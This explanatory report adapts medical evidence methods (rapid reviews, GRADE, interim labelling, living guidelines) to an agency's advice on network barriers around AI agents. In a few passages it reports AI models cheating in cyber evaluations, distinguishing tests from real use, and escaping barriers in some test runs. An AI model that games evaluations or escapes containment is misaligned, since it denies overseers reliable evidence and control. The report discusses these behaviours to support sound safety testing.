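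**Screening.** In a full review, two people independently decide which studies are relevant. Garritty and colleagues suggest that both screen about a fifth of the records, and that one person carries on alone if the two agree well enough. They measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

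Suppose two screeners read 200 records and each keeps 20. They would agree on 82% of the records by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), because each rejects 90% of them. If they keep 18 of the same records, they agree on 98%, and κ is 0.16 / 0.18, or 0.89, which passes the suggested threshold of 0.8. If they keep only 12 of the same records, they still agree on 92%, but κ is 0.56 and both should keep screening.

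**Appraisal.** Reviewers judge each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its design pushed the result in one direction. In a rapid review, one person makes this judgement and another checks it. Reviewers use the same process to copy important numbers out of the studies. Garritty and colleagues discourage skipping appraisal altogether.

**Synthesis.** When the studies are similar enough, a full review combines their results into one estimate, called a meta-analysis. A rapid review may only describe and compare the studies, or take figures from an existing systematic review. The team may also rate the certainty of the evidence only for the main comparison and the critical outcomes.

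Review teams should then tell readers which shortcuts they took and how these may have affected the findings. Cochrane's methods group checked 128 rapid reviews against the previous version of the guidance and found that many teams did not get their search peer reviewed. Lack of time was a common reason for departing from the guidance.

### How often shortcuts change the answer

Haby, Chapman and colleagues (2016), in *What are the best methodologies for rapid reviews of the research evidence*, found no agreed definition of a rapid review and little evidence on how the shortcuts taken in such reviews affect their conclusions.

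Marshall and colleagues ran the largest test. They took the main meta-analysis from each of 2,512 Cochrane reviews, removed the studies that a given shortcut would have missed, and recalculated the result. The results were odds ratios, which compare the odds of an event in two groups. An odds ratio of 0.80 means the odds were a fifth lower with the treatment.

| Shortcut | Result moved by less than 5% | Moved by 5% or more | Lost all data |
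|---|---|---|---|
| Search PubMed only | 81.0% | 15.1% | 3.9% |
| Last 20 years only | 70.8% | 18.4% | 10.8% |
| Leave out trials with under 50 people | 68.4% | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Last 5 years only | 19.1% | 31.5% | 49.4% |
| Largest trial only | 34.0% | 64.2% | 1.8% |

Searching only PubMed, a free database of medical research, affected results the least. In 19% of cases, it changed the result by at least 5% or lost all the data. A 5% change would turn an odds ratio of 0.80 into 0.84, which would seldom alter advice. A 20% change would turn it into 0.96, removing most of the apparent benefit. Changes that large, together with the cases that lost all the data, made up about a tenth of all cases.

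A changed odds ratio isn't necessarily wrong. The studies that the shortcuts missed were more likely to have a high or unclear risk of bias on most of the measures the researchers checked, so the quick result may sometimes have been the better one. A team that finds no studies at all knows it has a problem and can search further. But the test overstated how well the shortcut works, because it assumed that a PubMed search would find every study listed there. Marshall and colleagues cite a check of 120 reviews in which MEDLINE, the main part of PubMed, contained 92.3% of the relevant articles, but the reviewers' searches found only 72.6%.

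*Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches* (Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues, 2018) examined conclusions rather than estimates. The researchers repeated the searches for 60 Cochrane reviews in 14 shortened forms and asked the original authors whether the remaining evidence would have changed their conclusions. Counting a loss of certainty as a change, conclusions changed in 8% of cases with the most thorough short search (three databases plus reference lists) and in 27% with the worst (Embase alone). Searching two databases, or one database plus reference lists, reversed the conclusion in about 2% of cases. So when a reasonable short search changes a conclusion, it usually makes reviewers less certain rather than leading them to the opposite conclusion.

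Real rapid reviews combine several shortcuts. In *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening*, Affengruber, Wagner and colleagues (2020) ran nine small reviews, three on each of three topics, using a brief PubMed search and one person to screen the results. All six reviews of cancer treatments led to the same conclusion as the full Cochrane review, though three did so with less certainty. The third topic was whether unconditional cash payments improve poor people's health, and only one of its three reviews led to the same conclusion as the Cochrane review. The other two found too little evidence for the Cochrane authors to draw any conclusion.

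Nine reviews are too few for a reliable error rate, but the reason for the failure matters for AI. A narrow search works when researchers publish where reviewers look. The electronic search found only 7 of the 21 relevant studies on cash payments, and the rest were either grey literature or in journals that PubMed doesn't list. Single screeners then overlooked some of the studies it had found.

### How much error people will accept

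In *Trading certainty for speed*, Wagner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2017) asked decision makers and guideline developers to choose between two imaginary reviews: a systematic review that would take 18 months and be certain to give the right answer, and a rapid review that would take three months but carry some risk of a wrong one. The median added risk that the 325 respondents would accept was 10%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 5% to 15%. For a question about drugs that prevent heart disease, the median was 6.5%.

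The researchers recruited through professional networks, so the sample wasn't random. Four-fifths of the respondents lived in Europe or in South and Central America. All three scenarios were medical and hypothetical, and individual answers ranged from 0% to 50%. The survey left out the clinicians and patients who would bear the consequences of a mistake. The survey therefore doesn't establish that 10% is a reasonable limit for advice on AI agents.

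Even within medicine, comparing the two sets of figures doesn't give a clear answer. A 2% risk of an opposite conclusion is well inside the limit. An 8% risk of a changed or less certain conclusion also looks acceptable, but with only 60 reviews, the true figure could have been as high as 18%. Marshall and colleagues suggest searching only PubMed when time or money is short, and doing a fuller review for national guidelines and drug licensing.

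Whether an extra 10 percentage points of risk is worth accepting depends on how much harm delay does. In the first case of the worked example on network barriers, each month of delay did 2 units of harm and a reversal did 8. The extra risk therefore adds 0.8 units of expected harm through lost trust, the same as 12 days of delay. Firms would also waste money on useless barriers until the agency noticed its mistake. On those numbers, waiting more than a year for a full review would be hard to defend.

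### What a review of an AI deployment can draw on

Most of the evidence about AI agents in use is grey literature, so a team that searched only two academic databases would repeat the failure on cash payments. The team has to go directly to the institutes, developers and firms that hold the information. Four kinds of evidence are available in 2026.

Independent evaluations are the nearest thing to a clinical study. An institute can give several models the same task under the same conditions and compare them, as AISI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra against earlier OpenAI models. But a simulation doesn't measure how often an agent will do damage in an ordinary firm, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason to read the full test reports and not just the scores.

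A test with no escapes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. An agent that escapes in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 test runs behind a barrier without escaping (0.99 to the power of 300). A firm that ran this agent 1,000 times a day would see about ten escapes a day.

A developer's system card describes a model's tests and safeguards and is usually published when the model is released. It can cover experiments that outsiders lack the access to repeat. But the developer chooses what to test and what to publish, and has money at stake. A reviewer can reasonably give more weight to a developer's report that its model misbehaved, which it had little reason to invent, than to its report that a safeguard worked.

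Incident reports come from real deployments. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a particular failure can happen, and it may show how. But the reports can't show how often failures happen, and the worst-run firms may be the least likely to notice them. A reviewer should use these reports to decide which failures to guard against and shouldn't treat a rising count as proof that the danger is growing.

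Expert elicitation means asking specialists for their judgements in a structured way. An agency might ask each expert separately for a probability and their reasons, show everyone the anonymous answers, and then ask again. WHO used a simpler method in 2014, when it found essentially no comparative studies on protective equipment for Ebola. Staff quickly surveyed health workers who had returned from West Africa about the equipment they had worn. An AI agency could phone 30 firms that run agents and ask what they had tried and what went wrong. Such answers are only as good as the respondents' experience, and few people have much experience with a system released two months ago. Many of those who do will work for its developer. Morgan and colleagues accept that an urgent panel may have to include experts with conflicts of interest, if the organisation declares any change to its usual rules.

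All four kinds of evidence age quickly. When Marshall and colleagues limited their meta-analyses to the last five years of research, nearly half had no data left. A reviewer who accepted only tests of the models firms run today might have to discard everything more than a few months old. It is better to keep the older tests and mark them as indirect evidence, as a WHO panel would with studies of a related virus. They will be a fair guide to whether an agent can misuse a password it holds, but a poor one to whether a particular barrier still works.

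The evidence mostly lacks controlled comparisons, in which the same agent does the same work with and without a safeguard. An AI agency can run some of these comparisons itself. It has an advantage over a health agency because a tester can reset an agent to the same starting point, which is impossible with a patient. A tester could give the agent one task 200 times with the safeguard and 200 times without it, which might take days. The agency can then run the same test on the next model.

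These differences change where a team in a hurry should spend its time. In the medical studies, researchers measured how much a quick search loses compared with a thorough one. With AI agents, even a perfect search would return mostly weak evidence, so careful appraisal matters more. There is some support for this in medicine too. Marshall and colleagues cite earlier work by Egger and others, who concluded that researchers with limited resources might do better to assess bias rigorously in fewer studies than to search everywhere.

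Public bodies have already summarised evidence on AI fairly quickly. The interim *International Scientific Report* of May 2024, for example, surveyed the safety of advanced AI as a whole. A rapid review, as Garritty and colleagues describe it, would instead address one narrow question, such as the one about barriers, and document its search and shortcuts so that others could repeat the work.

For the barrier question, a team with three weeks could follow WHO's emergency steps. It would spend the first few days phoning firms to find out what they are unsure about, then write a two-page plan and appoint a panel. In the second week, some members would collect test reports, system cards and incident reports while others ran the comparison with and without a barrier. The panel would meet online in the third week and note beside each recommendation whether it relied on tests, incidents or opinion.

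The team can publish its advice in stages. For dangerous situations such as a chemical spill, Morgan and colleagues describe starting with advice that guards against the worst case, then relaxing it as information comes in. They note that officials can justify moving families out of their homes for a few days or weeks, but not easily for months or years. Similarly, an agency could advise firms to keep agents away from payment systems for the three weeks, then use the panel's findings to decide which agents could safely regain access.

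## Labelling how provisional the advice is

After its three weeks, the panel working on network barriers would have a list of recommendations, some much better supported than others. If the agency labels the whole list "interim", readers learn that the agency will eventually replace it. They may also guess that the evidence is thin, or that the agency doesn't much mind whether they comply, and either guess could be wrong.

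The word "interim" does not distinguish between a document's status, the certainty of its evidence and the strength of its recommendations. Status is whether the issuer plans to replace the document, and when. Certainty is how confident the authors are that the evidence gives the right answer. Strength is how firmly they advise an action. The four invented recommendations below, with illustrative ratings, could all appear in the same interim document.

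| Recommendation | Certainty | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Don't give an agent a password it doesn't need | High | Strong |
| Keep a means of halting any agent that can reach critical systems | Low | Strong |
| Cut agents off from the internet | High | Conditional |
| Put a separate network barrier around each agent | Low | Conditional |

An agent without an internet connection can't send data out over the internet. Advice to disconnect agents is still conditional, because many firms run them specifically to search the web.

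A document's interim or formal status depends on the issuer's plans and may have little to do with the evidence. An agency could replace an interim document with a formal one without changing any recommendation, so a firm that waits for the formal version before following the password advice may gain nothing.

### How GRADE rates certainty

Most health bodies use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. More than 110 organisations endorse it, according to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, and WHO adopted it in 2007. GRADE rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low.

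The design of the studies sets the starting point. As WHO explains in a summary of its methods, evidence from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, starts at high. Evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons:

- the researchers designed or ran the studies in a way that could bias the result;
- the evidence is indirect, because it comes from different people, settings or outcomes;
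- the evidence is imprecise, because there is too little data to pin down the size of the effect;
- the studies are inconsistent with one another;
- researchers probably left unwelcome results unpublished.

Reviewers can raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if a bigger dose produces a bigger effect, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

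Suppose the agency's testers run an agent 400 times, with a network barrier in 200 runs chosen at random. The agent reaches a forbidden system in 10 runs without the barrier and in 3 runs with it. Because the comparison is randomised, its rating starts at high. The barrier cut the rate by 3.5 percentage points, but with so few events the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 7 points, so the panel lowers the rating to moderate for imprecision. The testers also used a simulated network that few firms' networks closely resemble, so the panel lowers the rating again, to low. Another panel might lower it to very low because firms will soon be running a newer model, but readers can see which step the two panels disagree about.

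GRADE was designed for medical treatments, and its fit with AI is untested here, but its starting points carry over reasonably well. A set of incident reports with no comparison group would start at low and probably finish at very low, however alarming the incidents were.

### What strong and conditional recommendations ask of the reader

A panel makes a strong recommendation when it is confident that the good effects of following it outweigh the bad ones, and a conditional recommendation when it is less sure. That judgement depends on the certainty of the evidence, the size of the benefits and harms, the cost, and how much people care about each outcome. GRADE originally called conditional recommendations "weak", but public health bodies now mostly use "conditional". *Challenges in applying the GRADE approach in public health guidelines* adds that a panel should specify the conditions.

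The WHO handbook explains what each strength of recommendation means for three kinds of reader. The last column lists possible equivalents of these readers for advice on AI agents.

| Reader | Strong | Conditional | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Most people would want this, and only a few would not | Most would want it, but many would not | A firm that runs agents |
| Clinician | Most patients should receive it, and managers can use it to measure quality of care | Different choices suit different patients, who will need help to decide | An auditor or security consultant |
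| Policy-maker | Can adopt it as policy in most situations | Needs substantial debate first | A regulator |

An auditor using this scheme could mark a firm down for ignoring a strong recommendation, but not for considering a conditional one and rejecting it.

People's values can make advice conditional even when they agree on the facts. *GRADE guidelines* (Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues, 2013) describes a study of people at risk of an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Most would accept a 22% risk of serious bleeding from a drug that cut their chance of a stroke by 8%, but a few would accept only a small risk. Similarly, a bank and a design studio could sensibly make different choices based on the same test report on barriers.

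The wording of a recommendation should match its strength. WHO's handbook reserves "should" for strong recommendations and "suggest" or "consider" for conditional ones. It also warns against the phrase "not recommended", because readers can't tell whether the panel advises against something or has no advice to give. Firms would face the same ambiguity if an agency wrote "unsupervised agents are not recommended".

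### Strong advice on weak evidence

Panels should rarely make a strong recommendation on evidence of low or very low certainty. If they don't know how large the benefits and harms are, they can hardly be confident that one outweighs the other.

Andrews and colleagues give hormone replacement therapy as a cautionary example. In the 1990s, observational studies suggested that it substantially reduced heart disease in postmenopausal women, and equally weak evidence suggested that it increased breast cancer. Panels' recommendations were strong, or doctors took them to be strong, and many doctors enthusiastically urged the therapy on their patients. Randomised trials later disproved the heart benefit, at least for women well past the menopause, and confirmed the cancer risk. With a conditional recommendation, women who were more worried about cancer would have had good reason to decline.

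GRADE allows five exceptions, which Andrews and colleagues describe as cases where the panel would regret little if its advice proved misguided. The AI examples in the table are invented.

| Situation | Medical example | AI example | Strong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible benefit when life is at risk | Oseltamivir for bird flu | Disconnect an agent that is disrupting a hospital's systems, even if that may not stop it | For |
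| Uncertain benefit, certain harm or high cost | Whole-body scans to look for cancer | Rebuild a working network around an untested product | Against |
| Benefits seem equal, one option clearly safer or cheaper | Antibiotics rather than surgery for an early stomach lymphoma | Read-only access, where an agent seems to work as well with it | For the safer option |
| Benefits known to be equal, one option possibly more harmful | Some blood-pressure drugs in pregnancy | Of two equally good agents, the one that reports link to data leaks | Against the riskier option |
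| Modest benefit, possible catastrophe | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer | An agent in control of a power station's safety system | Against |

The test resembles the minimax regret rule but is narrower, because the panel considers only its regret for having given the advice, not for having kept quiet.

WHO's handbook is vaguer. It advises panels to be cautious about strong recommendations on weak evidence, and to make a conditional recommendation when members strongly disagree. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), the newest statement of the rule, makes advice conditional "under all but special circumstances" when certainty is low.

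In practice the exceptions are common. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) counts 289 strong recommendations in WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012 that used GRADE. Of these, 160 (55.5%) relied on evidence of low or very low certainty. In *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*, Alexander, Brito and colleagues checked those 160 against the five situations. Only 25 fitted. In 33 cases the panel had rated the evidence as low or very low when it should have been moderate or high. Another 29 were good practice statements, which panels normally issue without a rating. The remaining 73 (46%) should have been conditional.

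Panels have a better reason to make strong recommendations on weak evidence in emergency medicine. In *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023) examined eight Irish national guidelines, half of them about emergencies. Of 151 strong recommendations, 64% relied on evidence of low or very low certainty or on no studies at all. Of those with some evidence, about seven in ten fitted one of the situations in which GRADE allows this, usually the life-threatening one. But none of the guidelines mentioned this, so doctors could not tell which ones were justified.

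A loose label may make the problem worse. Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, studied two groups of American guidelines, on heart disease and cancer, in which panels marked each recommendation as "evidence based" or "consensus based". Among heart recommendations with low-quality evidence, 56% of the consensus-based ones were strong without justification, compared with 31% of the evidence-based ones. For cancer the figures were 25% and 9%. The consensus-based recommendations may have had worse evidence even within the "low" category, so the label may not explain the whole gap. Still, if experts relax their standards when advice is labelled "consensus", they may do the same when it is labelled "interim".

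#### Does a deadly hazard justify it?

Some panels defend strong advice by arguing that people may die while researchers look for better evidence. *Strong Public Health Recommendations from Weak Evidence?* (Hanquet, Stefanoff and colleagues, 2015) describes European guidance on invasive meningococcal disease, which is rare but killed almost 9% of the people who caught it in 2011. The panel strongly recommended giving patients an antibiotic before they left hospital, to clear any remaining bacteria from the nose and throat. The evidence was very weak. The studies had 14 to 51 participants and measured whether patients still carried the bacteria, not whether anyone near them fell ill. But the antibiotic was cheap and did little harm, few patients needed it, and it might prevent a death.

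The same group considered antibiotics for people who had shared a plane or another vehicle with a patient. The disease was just as deadly and the evidence just as poor, but the group made only a weak recommendation. Tracing passengers can be expensive, and it may be impossible if they chose their own seats. So even people who defend strong advice on weak evidence didn't think a deadly hazard was enough by itself to justify it. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* sets similar conditions for life-threatening situations, requiring that the side effects be tolerable and the extra cost small.

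The advice to keep a means of halting AI agents is hard to classify because most damage by agents isn't life-threatening. The measure is cheap and probably useful, but that isn't one of GRADE's five situations. *Addressing Challenges When Applying GRADE to Public Health Guidelines* describes panels offering a similar reason, that people badly need a measure and nobody knows of any harm from it. That is weak support if nobody has looked for the harm. The agency does better to recommend against running an agent that nobody can halt. This wording fits the last row of the table for an agent connected to a water supply, since running the agent has a modest benefit and might end in catastrophe. It doesn't fit an agent that drafts marketing emails, so for that agent a strict panel would make the advice conditional or issue it as good practice without a rating.

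Strong advice to stop using agents for hospital rotas would fail the test even if patients' lives were at risk, because stopping is neither cheap nor harmless.

### Dates that readers can hold the issuer to

A review-by date is the published date by which the issuer must confirm, change or withdraw its advice. People confuse it with an expiry date, after which advice lapses unless somebody renews it. An update trigger is an event, such as a serious incident, that could happen at any time or not at all.

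WHO's record shows that the word "interim" guarantees little. In *An evaluation of emergency guidelines issued by the World Health Organization*, Norris, Sawin and colleagues (2018) collected 175 documents that WHO produced for four outbreaks. They classed 87 as guidelines because these contained their own recommendations.

| Share of guidelines | H1N1 flu (2009) | H7N9 flu (2013) | MERS (2013) | Ebola (2014–16) |
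|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Interim" in the title | 13% | 40% | 56% | 37% |
| Expiry or update date | 53% | 0% | 19% | 8% |
| Median score for rigour | 13% | 7% | 5% | 7% |

The H1N1 guidelines seldom had "interim" in the title, but about half had a date. For Ebola, 19 guidelines had "interim" in the title, but only four guidelines, interim or not, had a date, so at least 15 of the 19 did not indicate when to look for a new version. Eight more Ebola guidelines promised regular updates without giving dates.

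The scores for rigour come from AGREE II, a 23-item checklist that assessors use to judge how well a guideline's developers did their work and reported it. The scores are percentages of the maximum, and they are very low. Norris and colleagues caution that experts built the tool for ordinary clinical guidelines, not for emergencies, when there is less time and evidence. The assessors also judged only what each document reported, so a panel that had worked carefully but left out its methods would score badly. The same guidelines had median scores of 78% to 89% for clarity. WHO's staff had written clear instructions but hardly explained where they came from. Norris and colleagues point out that even a team short of time can describe what it did.

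The Ebola guidelines weren't especially quick either. WHO published them an average of 178 days after it first graded the outbreak in Sierra Leone as an emergency on 25 July 2014, or around mid-January 2015. The timing varied widely, with a standard deviation of 200 days. The researchers looked only at the latest version of each document, so some may have been updates of earlier advice, and the average probably overstates how long health workers waited for a first version.

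Norris and colleagues concluded that every emergency document, and especially any labelled "interim", should have a review-by date and enough staff to review it by then. WHO now requires the date, but finding staff for the review can be as hard as finding them for the original guideline. Norris adds that the trials needed for the review may not have been done.

The issuer should therefore schedule the review for when it will have new evidence. WHO's handbook says interim guidelines should indicate when more evidence is expected and, from that, when an update is expected. If the agency has a second round of barrier tests due in March, April is a sensible review-by date. The password advice could go a year without review.

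The issuer should also tell readers what to do if it misses the date. Readers should continue with a measure that is cheap and protective, but be free to stop an expensive one. Otherwise, an agency that has run out of staff will cost them money indefinitely. Without such an instruction, cautious firms will keep following old advice while others drop it, and both can claim to be doing what the agency wanted.

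### A full label for one recommendation

The label below is illustrative. No agency has issued the advice in it, and the test results are all invented, some for the earlier GRADE example and a few for this one.

| Part of the label | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Action | We suggest that you put a separate network barrier around each AI agent that can change records or send data outside your organisation. |
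| Audience | Organisations that run agents on their own networks. This advice is not for home users. |
| Status | Interim. Issued 11 January 2027. We expect to publish formal guidance in 2028. |
| Strength | Conditional. If you would have to rebuild your network, limit the agent's permissions instead. |
| Certainty | Low. |
| Basis | In 400 test runs of one agent on a simulated network, it reached a forbidden system in 10 of 200 runs without a barrier and 3 of 200 with one. The barrier also blocked legitimate work in 16 runs. We have two incident reports and the views of 30 firms, but no comparison from live use. |
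| Review-by date | 12 April 2027. If we have not reviewed the advice by then, treat it as withdrawn. |
| Update triggers | A confirmed case of an agent getting through a barrier of this kind. Results from our second round of tests, due in March. |
| What would reverse it | Evidence that barriers make organisations less safe, for example by giving attackers one point from which to control every agent. We would then advise you to remove them. |

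The other version is a single line: "Interim advice: put a separate network barrier around each AI agent."

A bank whose agents move money would probably install barriers whether it read the single line or the full label, but it would also learn from the full label to expect some blocked work and to check again in April. A ten-person firm with an old network can't tell from the single line whether the agency expects it to spend a month's revenue on new equipment. It would learn from the full label that it can limit the agent's permissions instead. An insurer deciding what to demand of its customers might turn the single line into a condition of cover. The full label gives it good reason not to, since the recommendation is conditional and may be gone in three months.

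An agency will be most tempted to leave out the entry on reversal, because including it means admitting in public that the advice could be harmful. The entry also needs to distinguish reversal from withdrawal. In a reversal, the agency tells people to do the opposite of what it told them before. If the March tests showed that barriers made no difference, the agency would only withdraw the advice, and firms that already had barriers could keep them. By working out beforehand what would justify a reversal, an agency also learns what to look for in its tests, which in this case should include an attack on the barrier itself.

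### Will anyone read it?

A busy engineer may read the action and skip the other eight rows, so the most important parts should be hard to miss. After a recommendation on nutrition counselling for the caregivers of overweight young children, for example, WHO printed "strength of recommendation: conditional; very low quality evidence" in brackets. The barrier advice could carry "Conditional; low certainty; review by 12 April 2027" directly under the action, with the rest on a linked page for auditors, insurers and anyone who wants to challenge the advice.

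The more worrying objection is that firms will use an honest label as an excuse. Some members of WHO's own panels had a similar fear. In interviews for *A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations* (2016), they said they had made strong recommendations on weak evidence because they expected people to ignore conditional ones. Politics and panel members' confidence in benefits they had formally rated as uncertain also played a part. The fear that conditional advice would be ignored had some basis, since Chong and colleagues cite research in which strong WHO recommendations were adopted more often than conditional ones.

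Part of that gap is intended, since many readers can reasonably decline a conditional recommendation. A firm that wants an excuse will find a broader one in a single "interim" label, which lets it put off everything in the document, including the password advice. With separate labels, it can cite the low certainty of the barrier advice only to put off that advice. Labelling every recommendation strong works only until readers notice. If more than half of an agency's strong recommendations rely on weak evidence, an engineer who can follow only some of them cannot tell which ones matter.

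A full label can still reduce compliance, and the model for deciding when to issue advice gives a rough idea of how large a reduction an agency could tolerate. In the model's first case, advice without a clear label beat waiting by 1.6 units, assuming that every firm complied and that a reversal would lose 8 units of trust. If a full label cut that loss to 3, labelled advice would do better than unlabelled advice as long as at least 42% of firms still complied. If the label cut it only to 6, at least 77% would have to comply. The case for a full label therefore depends heavily on how much trust it saves when the advice changes, which researchers have studied in experiments on stated uncertainty and forewarning.

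## Keeping guidance up to date

The agency in the barrier example has promised to review its advice by 12 April 2027. If nobody there is assigned to read new test results and incident reports in the meantime, the panel will know little more in April than it did in January. Some health agencies have made that reading a permanent task.

The issuer of a living guideline continually monitors the evidence and changes individual recommendations when triggers agreed in advance are met. In a periodic revision, the issuer instead reopens the whole document on a schedule. For example, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updates a 2025 edition after a conference in May 2026. Its editors explain that they changed it because autonomous agents had spread and misuse had grown. But a result that comes out a month after this edition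 may have to wait most of a year for the next one.

People also mistake web pages that staff edit without notice for living documents. The *Second key update* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, is dated 25 November 2025 and marked as updated on 1 June 2026, but it doesn't list the changes. The department's *First key update* (2025) has the same update date, so this was probably routine maintenance. A reader who had relied on either page would still have to compare it with an old copy to see what changed.

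How often the text changes is a poor test of whether guidance is living. A guideline is still living if somebody has been searching for evidence throughout, even if its panel hasn't changed a word in two years. A software company's help page may change every week without being living, because staff edit it whenever they like and keep no record.

### Which advice is worth watching

*How frequently should "living" guidelines be updated?* (Turner, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) lists the three usual criteria for choosing a topic for a living guideline: the topic matters for decisions, the existing evidence is uncertain, and new evidence that could change the advice is likely soon. The issuer also needs enough staff to do the work.

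The barrier advice meets all three criteria, since firms are deciding now whether to buy barriers, the certainty is low and a second round of tests is due in March. The password advice is at least as important, but its evidence is already firm and nobody expects a study to overturn it. The advice to keep a way to halt each agent is harder to classify. It has little evidence behind it, but if nobody is running tests that might improve that evidence, weekly searches will find nothing, and an agency would do better to spend the time running a test itself.

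### The cycle

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) maintained 26 living guidelines on COVID-19. Its staff searched for new studies every week, checked ongoing trials every month, and collected questions from users and committee members, according to *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024).

**Trigger.** When a trigger occurs, the issuer must reconsider the recommendation, but it may well change nothing. McFarlane and colleagues give four examples:

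- researchers publish a study that could affect the advice;
- policy or law changes substantially;
- a drug leaves the market, or a regulator issues an important safety warning about it;
- data from ordinary care show that the disease itself has changed, so that many more or fewer patients die or need hospital.

Living guidelines need a standing panel that can meet when a trigger occurs. Cheyne, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *What could health technology assessment learn from living clinical practice guidelines?*, report from their own experience that panel members are more willing to make a decision on uncertain evidence when they know they can revisit it within weeks or months. This willingness is useful to an agency that would otherwise issue no guidance, though knowing they can revisit a decision might also make members less careful.

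**Publication.** Each version needs a number and a record of what changed. The best checklist for this comes from Akl, Khabsa and colleagues (2024), in *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*. They wrote it for reviews of evidence rather than for guidelines, but most of it carries over. Authors should put the version number in the title, name what triggered the new version, and describe and justify any changes to the methods and results. If nothing changed, they should say so. An illustrative log for the barrier advice might look like this:

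| Version | Date | Trigger | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11 January 2027 | First issue | We suggest a barrier around each agent that can change records or send data outside the organisation. |
| 1.1 | 3 February 2027 | Readers' questions | "Outside" includes rented cloud storage. The advice is the same. |
| 2.0 | 12 April 2027 | Second round of tests | We now suggest barriers only for agents that can move money. If you have installed others, you may keep them. |
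| 2.0, confirmed | 12 July 2027 | Review-by date | Nothing. We found one new study, which agrees with the advice. |

The last entry is easy to leave out, but without it a reader in August can't tell whether the agency has checked the advice or forgotten about it.

**Retirement.** Akl and colleagues ask authors to state at the outset when they plan to stop updating, or to say that they have no plan. Based on the selection criteria, an agency can stop once firms no longer face the decision, once the evidence is so firm that another study would hardly matter, or once little new research is appearing. It may also stop because it runs out of money or replaces the advice with a formal standard.

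A guideline retired from living mode still stands, unlike one that has been withdrawn, but nobody is monitoring the evidence for it. The issuer should therefore print the date of the last evidence search at the top. Otherwise, readers may keep following the guidance after the reason for it no longer applies.

### How long recommendations last

McFarlane and colleagues, who all worked at NICE, measured the lifespans of 1,182 recommendations in the 26 COVID-19 guidelines between March 2020 and August 2022. They counted the time from publication until NICE updated or withdrew each one, and treated an updated recommendation as a new one. Recommendations still in force at the end had unknown lifespans, so the researchers used survival analysis, which counts them as having lasted at least until then.

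| Type of recommendation | Number | Days until a quarter had changed | Days until half had | Days until three-quarters had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,182 | 332 | 739 | 781 |
| Drug treatment | 205 | 161 | 335 | 775 |
| Other treatment | 80 | 354 | 775 | 775 |
| Diagnosis | 146 | 328 | 368 | 795 |
| Organisation of services | 620 | 643 | 739 | 781 |
| Based on numerical studies | 60 | 123 | 321 | Not reached |
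| Based on committee consensus | 1,074 | 334 | 739 | 781 |

Half of the recommendations lasted at least two years, longer than the researchers expected. However, an earlier analysis had put the median for whole NICE guidelines at five years. Advice on drugs changed fastest, probably because new trial results came out constantly. Recommendations based on quantitative studies also changed quickly, while those based on a committee's opinion tended to last until somebody had a reason to revisit them.

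The two-year median is a weaker guide to how quickly evidence changes than it seems. Half the recommendations had ended by day 739 and three-quarters by day 781, so about a quarter ended at ages within six weeks of one another. If advice went out of date at a constant rate with the same median, that quarter would have taken about two years to end. The most likely explanation is that NICE withdrew or merged guidelines in bulk. The researchers counted both as "major" changes, and they note that withdrawal was common for advice on organising services.

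The study also measured when NICE changed its advice, which may be long after the advice became wrong. Nine-tenths of the recommendations relied on consensus and cited no study. For those, monitoring research could easily find nothing even if the advice was poor. Once NICE had decided on an update, it took 29 days on average to publish it.

### How often to look

The Australian stroke guidelines were among the first to become living (continually updated) guidelines, and their staff began by searching every month for evidence on all 88 topics. Turner and colleagues then asked the experts who maintain the guidelines whether monthly searches were necessary. They received 57 assessments from 33 people, covering half the topics. The experts wanted continual updating to go on in 86% of the assessments, but wanted monthly searches in only 5%. Yearly searches were the most popular choice, at 30%.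 The respondents do the reviewing themselves, and several complained about the workload, so their answers partly reflect how much work they can manage.

The search records are better evidence. New studies had appeared on 40 of the 44 topics since 2017, but the advice had changed on only eight and was being revised on six more. The panel on spasticity, or muscle stiffness after a stroke, considered 104 studies, added 41 to its evidence and left its advice unchanged. New evidence usually supported the existing advice. The team now searches for new studies every three months.

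Wiles, Hibbert and colleagues (2024) evaluated the same project in *Is it possible to make ‘living’ guidelines?*, measuring workload rather than financial cost. Of 41 developers who answered, 23 said living methods had increased their workload, while four said the methods had reduced it because each update was smaller. Developers also wanted the workload to be more predictable and worried about future funding.

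Users seemed to like the result, and 69% of those who answered said they trusted it more than the old static version. But only 178 of the 18,240 people on the mailing list answered even one question, and they were probably the keenest. Annual visitors to the website tripled between 2016 and 2020, which the researchers take as a good sign. But much of that growth may have come from the new edition released in September 2017, before the living pilot started in 2018. Page views quadrupled in the three months after that release.

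### One recommendation's history

WHO's advice on remdesivir, an antiviral drug, shows how the cycle can change a single recommendation. In October 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug for COVID-19. An American trial of 1,062 hospital patients, ACTT-1, had found that patients given remdesivir recovered in a median of 10 days, compared with 15 for those who weren't. WHO's panel cared more about whether patients survived. WHO's own much larger trial, Solidarity, had just reported almost identical death rates with and without the drug.

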